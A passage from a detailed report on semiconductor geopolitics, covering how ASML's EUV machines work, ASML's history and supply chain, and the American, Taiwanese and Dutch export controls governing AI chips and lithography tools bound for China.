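ASML has an obvious interest in this comparison, but its customers' purchases support it. TSMC moved layers to EUV as soon as it trusted the machines. Memory makers are now doing the same, as ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese fabs, which can't buy EUV machines, still rely on multiple patterning for their most advanced chips.

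### Inside an EUV machine

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a near-vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. This makes it very different from a DUV machine.

The machine makes EUV light from tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about a third as wide as a human hair. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma at more than 200,000 °C. The plasma gives off EUV light in all directions. A curved mirror behind it, called the collector, gathers part of this light and focuses it towards the rest of the machine. A flow of low-pressure hydrogen helps keep tin from coating the mirror.

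An ordinary mirror would absorb nearly all EUV light. EUV mirrors instead have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections add up. Even so, each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after 11 reflections about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. The light source therefore has to be extremely bright to expose wafers at a useful speed, and this requirement delayed EUV for years.

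The mask must also be a mirror. It carries the chip pattern in a material that absorbs EUV light, so only the bare areas reflect. Six more mirrors then shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. An error in any mirror's shape would blur the image. According to Zeiss, the German company that makes them, if one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high.

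The machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, each at most 26 by 33 millimetres. A thin strip of light sweeps across the mask while the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions on separate stages. Motors and sensors hold the stages in position to within about a nanometre, because each layer must line up with the ones below. While the machine exposes one wafer, it measures the next on a second wafer stage. At 220 wafers an hour, it makes close to a hundred exposures on each wafer in about 16 seconds. The *Financial performance* part of ASML's annual report notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at this precision.

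### Who makes the critical parts

ASML designs the machine, makes some of its parts, and assembles and tests it. About 80% of the cost of materials goes to ASML's 5,100 outside suppliers. Many EUV components have only one supplier, because a second would have to invest heavily to make a few dozen parts a year.

Carl Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of Zeiss, makes all of ASML's critical optics, including the lenses for its DUV machines, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML warns investors that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can build, and that it could hardly stay in business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. Trumpf, another German company, makes the powerful carbon dioxide lasers that hit the tin. ASML's own Cymer unit in San Diego develops and builds the light source around them, including the droplet generator. A factory in Wilton, Connecticut, makes the module that holds and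 moves the mask.

ASML's EUV machine depends on Germany for its optics and lasers and on the United States for much of its light source. ASML also has factories in South Korea and in Linkou and Tainan in Taiwan, so a crisis in Taiwan could disrupt ASML as well as its largest customer. The Dutch contribution is mainly the design of the whole system, the stages, the software that controls them and the experience of making everything work together. A rival could hire engineers or copy individual parts more easily than it could reproduce that experience.

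### From Philips to EUV

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and ASM International, a small Dutch maker of chip equipment. Philips had developed a lithography machine in its research laboratory but had no good way of selling it. The machine moved wafers with oil hydraulics, which chipmakers did not want in their clean rooms, so the new company had to redesign it almost immediately. ASM International ran short of money and left in 1988. Philips kept ASML going through its early losses. TSMC, in which Philips also held a large stake, became an early customer.

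ASML's first big success was the PAS 5500, introduced in the early 1990s. ASML built it from modules that engineers could test separately and replace quickly, and nearly all the machines sold are still running. When ASML listed its shares in 1995, Japan's Nikon and Canon still led the market.

Immersion lithography helped change that. Around 2002, most of the industry planned to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm, which needed new lasers and lenses made of calcium fluoride, a difficult crystal to grow. Burn Lin, an engineer at TSMC, argued for keeping 193 nm light and putting water under the lens. Water shortens the wavelength of light by a factor of about 1.44, so 193 nm light behaves like 134 nm light. This gave a shorter wavelength than the 157 nm plan without a new laser. ASML worked with TSMC on the idea and delivered its first immersion machines in 2004, about two years ahead of Nikon's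 first production model. Chipmakers that had set up their fabs around ASML's machines then had little reason to switch back.

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. American national laboratories took up similar work, drawing partly on knowledge from weapons research. When the US government cut funding for the work in the 1990s, Intel organised a consortium called EUV LLC with AMD and Motorola. From 1997, its members put roughly $250 million into research at the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia laboratories, in exchange for rights to the results.

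Intel wanted an experienced lithography company to build the machines, and the leading ones were foreign. Nikon asked to join, but American politicians objected to giving publicly developed technology to Japan, which many of them saw as the main threat to the American chip industry. In 1999 the US Department of Energy let ASML in instead. In return, ASML promised to set up research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy many of its components there.

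In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group (SVG), the last American maker of leading-edge lithography machines, in a deal valued at $1.6 billion when it was announced. SVG also had access to the consortium's results. The US government reviewed the sale on national security grounds and allowed it after ASML agreed to sell Tinsley, an SVG subsidiary that polished precision mirrors. The purchase gave ASML the Wilton factory and left the United States without a company that could compete with it in advanced lithography.

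### Why no rival finished the machine

The consortium showed that EUV lithography could work, but a production machine was still years away. ASML delivered two research machines in 2006 and introduced the first of its current series in 2013. The light source was the main obstacle. A production machine needed about 250 watts of EUV light, while the sources available in 2012 produced a few tens of watts at best. ASML and Cymer didn't reach 250 watts until 2017.

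Customers provided much of the money for the final stage of EUV development. In 2012 Intel bought 15% of ASML, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for about €3.85 billion in total. They also promised €1.38 billion for research on EUV and larger wafers. All three later sold their shares, and the plan for larger wafers was abandoned. But by funding EUV, the world's three most advanced chipmakers had tied themselves to one supplier.

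ASML also bought all or part of the companies that supplied the hardest parts. In October 2012 it agreed to buy Cymer, which was behind schedule with the light source, for about €2 billion. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics business, and to contribute about €760 million more to research and equipment for the High-NA mirrors. Zeiss could not easily have justified that spending alone, because ASML was the only possible buyer for the mirrors.

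ASML's lead in immersion machines, Zeiss's optics and money from customers probably contributed at least as much to ASML's monopoly as access to the American laboratories did. Nikon's exclusion from the American consortium, often given as the reason for the monopoly, certainly hurt Nikon, but Japan had its own EUV programme, and Nikon built a prototype by about 2008. Nikon and Canon both later gave up. By then, Nikon had lost most of the immersion market to ASML and had less income to spend on a machine with no firm delivery date.

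The small size of the market has discouraged newcomers since then. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025. If a new company had won a third of those orders at €200 million each, it would have taken in €3.2 billion, less than the €4.7 billion ASML spent on research that year across all its products. The newcomer would also have needed its own source of mirrors and a chipmaker willing to risk a fab on an unproven machine.

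### What gives the United States a hold on ASML

American export controls can apply to foreign products that use American parts or technology, but most of the deals in ASML's history brought in neither. The venture with ASM International was Dutch, the immersion work was mainly Dutch and Taiwanese, and the Zeiss stake is in a German company. Intel's shareholding also gave the US government no authority over ASML's exports, because the controls don't depend on who owns a company's shares.

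The Cymer purchase matters most today. EUV light sources come from San Diego, so ASML must follow American export rules to ship them, and every finished EUV machine contains controlled American parts. Those parts would have been American even if Cymer had stayed independent, but by buying the company, ASML gave up whatever freedom it might have had to replace it with a foreign supplier and put several thousand of its employees under American law. Cymer also makes lasers for DUV machines, though ASML can get those from Gigaphoton of Japan too.

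ASML got the Wilton factory, its second source of American parts, from SVG. Its EUV programme is based on American technology from EUV LLC. Accounts of ASML mention this link to American research most often, but it is harder to assess. Engineers have redesigned the machine many times since the 1990s, and it isn't obvious how much of a current model counts in law as a product of that research. The San Diego factory provides a much simpler basis for American control.

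American rules also restrict what US citizens and residents may do to support advanced Chinese fabs, even when the equipment has no American content. ASML lists these limits among its business risks, along with the licences it needs under Dutch and American law. To escape American jurisdiction, ASML would have to move the work in San Diego and Wilton elsewhere and find other engineers to do it, which would take many years for the light source alone.

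### Sales, prices and High-NA machines

ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, of which 279 were DUV and 48 were EUV. About a quarter of its €32.7 billion in total sales, €8.2 billion, came from servicing and upgrading machines already in customers' fabs. Machines bring in this revenue for a long time, since about 95% of those ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

A standard EUV machine costs somewhat more than €200 million, and an immersion DUV machine well under €100 million. Judging by ASML's annual report, a High-NA machine costs about €350 million. The company recorded two more High-NA sales in 2025 than in 2024, and its High-NA revenue rose by €0.7 billion.

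A few buyers account for much of ASML's revenue. The largest customer, almost certainly TSMC, paid ASML €7.8 billion in 2025, and the two largest together provided 38% of sales. Customers in China made up 29% of sales, though they received no EUV machines, while customers in Taiwan made up 26% and those in South Korea 25%.

The AI boom has pushed ASML's sales far above its plans. The company entered 2026 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders and a sales forecast of €34–39 billion for the year (ASML, 2026). By October it expected €44–45 billion, after record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €4.96 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). In 2024 ASML told investors to expect sales of €44–60 billion in 2030, so it is set to reach the bottom of that range four years early. It is now Europe's most valuable listed company (trend.at,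 2026, *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal*).

ASML can't build machines fast enough to meet demand. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines. It plans to add 30% in 2027, to reach about 85 EUV and 170 immersion machines, and is looking into another 30% for 2028. In October it said that even these increases would not meet demand in either year, and some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030. Chipmakers sometimes overstate their needs when equipment is scarce, and Nordqvist notes that interest in a future order is not a sale. But the shortage has already made upgrades more attractive, because they let a fab expose more wafers without waiting for a new machine. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should eventually make EUV machines considerably faster.

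High-NA machines are still used mostly for research. ASML recorded its first two sales in 2024 and four more in 2025. The number installed by the end of 2025 was probably somewhat higher, because ASML often records a sale only after the customer has tested and accepted the machine. Customers had exposed more than 400,000 wafers on them by then, and ASML expects the machines to start supporting volume production in 2027. Intel bought the first ones. TSMC has been more cautious, and said in 2025 that its A14 process, planned for 2028, would not need them.

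The case for High-NA resembles the original case for EUV. At the finest nodes, some layers need two or three exposures even with standard EUV, and a High-NA machine can print them in one. But its larger mirrors also reduce the depth over which the image stays sharp. This depth shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture, so it is about 2.8 times shallower than in a standard EUV machine, and the wafer must be flatter and the photoresist thinner.

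Each High-NA exposure also covers only half the usual area, at most 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 4.3 cm². The large AI dies discussed earlier measure about 8 cm². A fab would have to print such a die in two precisely aligned exposures, or the designer would have to split it into smaller dies and connect them through advanced packaging. AI chips may therefore benefit from High-NA later than phone processors do. Nvidia's current accelerators don't require it.

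### The other Dutch equipment makers

Two more Dutch companies supply machines that matter for AI chips. ASM International, ASML's former parent, leads in atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time. Chipmakers need more of it at 2 nm, where the film that controls each transistor has to wrap evenly around tiny sheets of silicon. BESI leads in machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies through direct copper contacts instead of solder balls. The contacts can be much closer together, so data moves between dies faster and with less energy. TSMC uses the technique to stack logic dies, and memory makers are considering it for future HBM. Both companies have foreign competitors, including Tokyo Electron in deposition and ASMPT in bonding. A fab that couldn't buy from them would lose time and probably some yield while it adapted its process to another supplier's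 machines.

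## How are Taiwan's factories used to keep AI chips from China?

TSMC can't run its fabs without American machines, and the United States uses that dependence to decide which chips TSMC may make for Chinese customers. These rules affect every fabless company, since all of them need a foundry. China has many AI chip designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and a unit of Alibaba. For chips at 7 nm and below, they have had three realistic manufacturers: TSMC, Samsung and China's SMIC. Samsung also depends on American machines, so the same rules apply to it. SMIC has to work without EUV.

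The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, also finds it convenient to supervise foundries. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that only a few fabs can make advanced AI chips, so those fabs can help check the many more companies that design and package the chips.

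### Cutting off Huawei

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still supply Huawei because its chips contained too little American content to fall under the de minimis rule. In May 2020, BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign fabs made with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company in mid-September. Huawei could still have bought chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS widened the rule to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

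Huawei provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but other customers soon took up the capacity. Huawei lost its only source of 5 nm phone processors and of the Ascend 910, its first large AI accelerator. The 2020 rule is still in force, but it works only if TSMC knows that the customer is Huawei.

### Limits on performance

In October 2022 BIS began to control AI chip exports to China based on the chips' performance, regardless of the buyer. Companies needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded both of two limits, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. The first limit was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second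 for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia responded to the limit on connection speed by selling China the A800, an A100 with a slower connection. After TSMC suspended work on advanced chips for Biren, Biren reportedly cut the connection speed of its own accelerator to get below the limit.

BIS concluded that some chips outside the rules could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. In October 2023 it dropped the connection limit and added a density measure, the computing score divided by the die area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest controls if its score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A 400 mm² die with a score of 2,400 has a density of 6, so it needs a licence although its score is only half the 4,800 limit. Without the density test, a Chinese company could have bought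 many small dies and joined them through advanced packaging.

BIS also put the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List. Foundries need a licence to send chips to any of them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

The performance limits still apply, but BIS relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026. It now decides case by case on chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exporter must certify, among other things, that the order will not take foundry capacity away from American customers (BIS, 2026). The new policy covers only exports from the United States (Baker McKenzie,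 *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). It therefore helps Nvidia sell in China, but does not help a Chinese designer that wants TSMC to make its chips in Taiwan and ship them to China.

### How Huawei got TSMC dies through Sophgo

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, the successor to the 910, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had last knowingly supplied Huawei four years earlier. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). TechSpot, citing Reuters' sources, reported that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC.

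TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the Commerce Department. Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, denied doing any business with Huawei. The department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained range from about two million to nearly three million. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at more than two million, citing government officials. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated nearly three million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million and valued the wafers at about $500 million.

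A rough calculation supports this range. At $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910B's, which makes about four million dies. At a 60% yield, 2.4 million would work. But none of the estimates comes from published shipping records, and they may share sources. Huawei still had the dies it had obtained before Sophgo was cut off, and two million would be enough for a million of its later 910C accelerators, which use two each, before any losses in packaging.

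In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. American rules allow penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sales (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). SemiAnalysis estimated those sales at $500 million, so the maximum would be $1 billion. BIS rarely imposes penalties close to the maximum. In 2023, for example, Seagate paid $300 million for shipping $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei (Claims Journal, 2025).

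In February 2026, BIS (2026) described a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials as the second-highest in its history, so it can't have imposed a billion-dollar penalty on TSMC before then. No settlement with TSMC had become public by early December 2026.

How much TSMC should have noticed is debatable. It had made the original Ascend 910, and it was unusual for a little-known designer to order millions of large dies. But BIS accepts that a foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but a designer could order a die with fewer transistors or have another company add the memory. American export law allows civil penalties even for unknowing violations, so TSMC's ignorance might reduce a penalty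 but would not rule one out.

### From checking chips to presuming the worst

In November 2024, a few weeks after the discovery, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips made at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule for all foundries, covering logic chips made at "16/14 nm" or below. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that BIS defines this threshold by reference to a white paper from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Foundries must presume that every chip the rule covers is a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the customer tells them.

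WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. A foundry could rely on a designer that BIS had approved or authorised. BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and none from mainland China. For other designers' chips, the foundry could do the packaging itself outside China and confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company could confirm the transistor count.

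A foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the dies by the transistor density of the node. At 7 nm, with around 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 330 mm². At 3 nm, with somewhat over 200 million per square millimetre, it reaches 30 billion at about 140 mm². At 16 nm, a chip would need more than 1,000 mm², which is larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. But several dies in one package can together exceed that area, so the rule counts the transistors in the finished package.

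The limit still allowed TSMC to make phone chips for Chinese companies. In May 2025 Xiaomi introduced one that TSMC makes at 3 nm, with 19 billion transistors on about 109 mm². A few Chinese AI chip designers also kept access to TSMC's 7 nm process, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Reuters, which wrote the story, could not verify the arrangements. American politicians doubted that the government was enforcing the rule, and in August 2026 a House member asked it to do so (Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

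BIS closed most of the remaining routes on November 19, 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), foundries have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. The same is true when the designer's parent company is in such a country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a Chinese company can't avoid the change by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

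TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets an American licence, The Straits Times reports. These customers can generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Samsung has reportedly suspended some shipments as well. The change also threatens Chinese chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026).

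| American measure | Effect on TSMC | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei rule, 2020 | Licence for almost any chip for Huawei | In force |
| Performance limits, 2022, revised 2023 | Licence for powerful AI chips for China | In force; case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the United States |
| Order to TSMC, November 2024 | Halt to AI chips at 7 nm and below for China | Largely overtaken by the broader foundry rule |
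| Foundry rule, January 2025 | Presumption that chips at 16/14 nm and below are restricted | In force; tightened on November 19, 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licences for AI chips worldwide | Never enforced; formally withdrawn on November 19, 2026 |

The November rule is an interim one, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

### Taiwan's own controls

American rules mainly restrict chips and machines going to China. Taiwan also restricts some exports, but its laws focus more on keeping TSMC's knowledge in Taiwan, and they apply to friendly countries as well.

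In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority added Huawei, SMIC and about 600 others to its own list of restricted foreign organisations. Taiwanese companies now need the government's permission to sell them controlled goods. This changed little for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei nearly five years earlier. It probably mattered more for Taiwanese makers of materials and equipment that use little American technology and so may fall outside American rules. Taiwanese officials can also inspect companies and prosecute people in Taiwan, which American officials cannot do.

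Taiwan's strongest law on chip technology dates from 2022, when the legislature amended the National Security Act to create a crime of economic espionage. Anyone who steals trade secrets in a "national core key technology" for China or another foreign power faces five to 12 years in prison. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries and included chipmaking at 14 nm and below.

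The first major case under this law involved a Japanese supplier. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process, after TSMC noticed unusual access to its files. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes etching machines. According to the prosecutors, Chen got former colleagues to hand over process information so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more orders for TSMC's 2 nm lines. The prosecutors sought a 14-year sentence for Chen, and in December they charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron had dismissed Chen and said it had found no evidence that the company had passed the information to anyone else.

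In November 2025 TSMC also sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined its American rival Intel, and prosecutors searched Lo's homes. Intel rejected the allegations.

Taiwan also limits which processes TSMC may use abroad. A law passed in April 2025 lets the government refuse overseas investments that would harm national security. Officials first described an "N−1" rule, under which foreign fabs must stay at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan, and later an "N−2" rule, which requires a gap of two generations. In July 2026, after TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, the cabinet promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)).

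The law's maximum fine is about NT$10 million (roughly $300,000), which would hardly deter TSMC. The government has other influence over TSMC, including a stake of about 6%. TSMC has its own reason to start new processes in Taiwan, where its research engineers work, so it is hard to tell how much the limit affects the company's decisions.

TSMC's fab in Nanjing, China, needs permission from both Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan approved it in 2016 for the 16 nm process, on the condition that its technology stay behind that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. The United States controls the American machines, spare parts and materials going into it. The fab had a standing American authorisation for several years, but Washington ended it on December 31, 2025 and replaced it with a licence for 2026. Annual licences let TSMC keep the existing lines running, but they give American officials a regular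 chance to change the terms. The American rules also cover sales within China, so the November presumption should apply to the 16 nm chips Nanjing makes for Chinese customers.

### What a foundry can and can't check

BIS chose node and transistor count as its tests because companies in the supply chain can verify them. TSMC knows which node it is using, how large each die is and roughly how many transistors the die holds. A Chinese designer now gains little by understating a chip's performance, since TSMC no longer has to rely on the designer's figures.

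A customer can still lie about who owns it or who will receive the chips. After the November change, TSMC told its staff to check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, according to The Straits Times. The checks cover intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS also cut back the fast track for chips handled by approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

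Newer chip designers can still get temporary "authorised" status if they are based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes on to BIS. In April, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for these companies to apply for full approval to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may keep the temporary status for only 180 days. Until BIS has examined them, the system relies heavily on the foundry's own checks, as it did with Sophgo.

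Even a perfect check of TSMC's customers wouldn't show where finished servers end up. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC has no reason to hold back its dies. Other companies build those dies into servers and sell the servers around the world, and TSMC can't tell whether a dealer later smuggles one into China. Only exporters, customs officers and data centre inspectors can catch that.

Chinese companies could also use chips legally outside China. After the United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign branches needed a licence to buy AI chips. In 2026 the Commerce Department said they did, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

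Renting computing power was simpler still, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing it over the internet is not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The November rule requires a licence for AI chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with a combined computing score above 12 million, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

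The broad presumption against Chinese designers also has a drawback for the United States. Designers of phone and car chips who lose access to TSMC will probably take some of their orders to SMIC, which would give SMIC income and the same kind of practice that TSMC got from making phone chips.

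## Who decides what ASML may sell to China?

SMIC can take orders away from TSMC only if it has machines to print the chips, and its best lithography machines come from ASML. The Dutch government issues the export licences for those machines, but it has made most of its decisions about China after US pressure. In the second week of December 2026, Congress was preparing to vote on the MATCH Act, a bill that would impose US rules on ASML if the Netherlands didn't adopt equivalent ones.

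### European, Dutch and American law

The European Union's dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. It contains a common list of products that need a licence to leave the EU, but national governments decide whether to grant licences. Most of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree by consensus on which goods to control. Russia is a member, and since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the group has struggled to agree on updates.

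The Wassenaar list covers any chip lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nm, which includes EUV machines. It covers other machines only if their resolution is 45 nm or finer, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.35. For an immersion machine, the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, so the list does not cover it.

EU law also lets a national government require licences for unlisted products on public security grounds, as the Netherlands did for immersion machines in 2023. The Dutch rule keeps the 45 nm limit but calculates resolution with a k₁ of 0.25, the theoretical minimum. This gives an immersion machine a resolution of about 36 nm, so it needs a licence, while a dry machine using the same light has a resolution of about 52 nm and doesn't.

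The Dutch rule also has a test for overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. At first it covered only immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. ASML's NXT:2000i has an error of about 1.4 nm and the older NXT:1980Di about 1.6 nm, so the rule covered the NXT:2000i but not the NXT:1980Di. Controlling overlay makes sense because multiple patterning depends on it.

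ASML needs a licence to send a listed machine anywhere outside the EU, and the Dutch minister for foreign trade decides case by case. The rule doesn't mention China. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict these decisions are. In January 2025 Reuters found that the government's public figures on dual-use exports left out most of ASML's sales to China.

American law applies to ASML through the American parts in its machines and its American staff. The machines contain less than 25% American content, which puts them below the ordinary de minimis threshold for US export controls. In October 2023 BIS therefore lowered the threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nm bound for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country controls itself. In December 2024 BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to much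 more foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

In both exceptions, Washington claims authority over a machine, then gives it up once the ally adopts a similar rule. The Dutch government has kept control of ASML's licences partly because American officials have chosen to let it.

### From the EUV licence to the 2025 rules

SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and the Dutch government granted ASML a licence to export it. According to a Reuters investigation from January 2020, American officials then held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. They also looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but an audit found too little American content in the machine. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired a few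 weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it. No customer in mainland China has received an EUV machine.

The next dispute was over immersion machines. In October 2022 the United States stopped its own toolmakers from supplying China's advanced fabs. The toolmakers complained that foreign competitors could keep selling, and American officials began pressing the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. That July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, including Nikon's immersion machines.

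The Dutch rule took effect on September 1, 2023. It covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion models, along with some of ASM International's deposition equipment. The government gave ASML licences to keep delivering the newly controlled machines until the end of the year, and Chinese customers took as many as they could get.

On January 1, 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of these models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It said this affected only a few Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for some shipments to stop before the agreed date. Later that month, ASML told investors it did not expect to receive any more licences to ship the NXT:2000i or newer models to China.

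On September 7, 2024, the Netherlands extended its licensing rule to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the machines BIS had brought under American control with its zero threshold. The minister cited security. ASML now had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one, but the change made little difference to which machines it could sell.

The latest extension of Dutch export controls took effect on April 1, 2025 and covers certain measuring and inspection machines. ASML expected it to have no further effect on its business. In November 2025 the EU added some lithography, deposition and inspection equipment to its common export control list, which had fallen behind national rules while the Wassenaar Arrangement was deadlocked. National governments still make the licensing decisions.

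| Type of machine | New sales to China, early December 2026 | Servicing machines already in China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV and High-NA EUV | None; the Netherlands has issued no licence since 2019 | No machines to service |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and later | Dutch licence needed; ASML doesn't expect to get one | Possible, with licences for controlled parts and software |
| Immersion, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Dutch licence needed; possible for fabs that make older chips | Possible, with licences for controlled parts and software |
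| Dry DUV | No Dutch licence needed; American rules can apply at advanced fabs | Largely free, but American staff may not help advanced fabs |
| Certain measuring and inspection machines | Dutch licence needed since April 2025 | Possible, with licences for controlled parts and software |

### How long machines run without ASML

By the end of 2023, Chinese customers had nearly 1,400 of ASML's lithography and measuring machines, according to the head of its Chinese business. Governments can influence what these machines produce only through servicing.

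A lithography machine needs regular maintenance because some parts wear out and others drift out of adjustment. The laser in an immersion machine, for example, fires up to 6,000 pulses a second, or about 63 billion a year if it fires a third of the time. Manufacturers rate the laser's discharge chamber, where the light forms, for some tens of billions of pulses, so a busy machine needs a new chamber about once a year. Engineers must also clean or replace optics, recalibrate the stages and install software updates. A one-nanometre increase in overlay error could make multiple patterning at 7 nm unprofitable, even though the machine would still run.

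Nobody has published a test of how long an immersion machine keeps working without ASML's support. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that some machines in China might stop working as early as 2025 without that support. That fits the laser estimate, but both assume that a fab has no spare parts and no other source of them. Chinese fabs have had years to build up stocks, and they can take parts from one machine to repair another.

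Past American bans offer only indirect evidence. In 2018 American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker that was still setting up its fab, and its plans for production collapsed within months. In 2022 they withdrew staff from YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. YMTC cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but its existing lines kept running. This suggests that a fab can keep running for some time without the toolmakers' support if its engineers already know the machines. But YMTC lost support mainly for etching, deposition and inspection machines, which are easier to maintain or replace than ASML's scanners.

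A servicing ban would probably reduce a fab's output and yield gradually instead of shutting it down. It would do the most damage to the most advanced production, where the margin for error is smallest. It would also give China's engineers a strong reason to learn to repair ASML's machines, and that knowledge would help anyone trying to build a Chinese equivalent.

### What ASML earns in China

ASML's sales in China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while governments were tightening the rules.

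| Year | Sales to China | Share of ASML's total sales |
|---|---|---|
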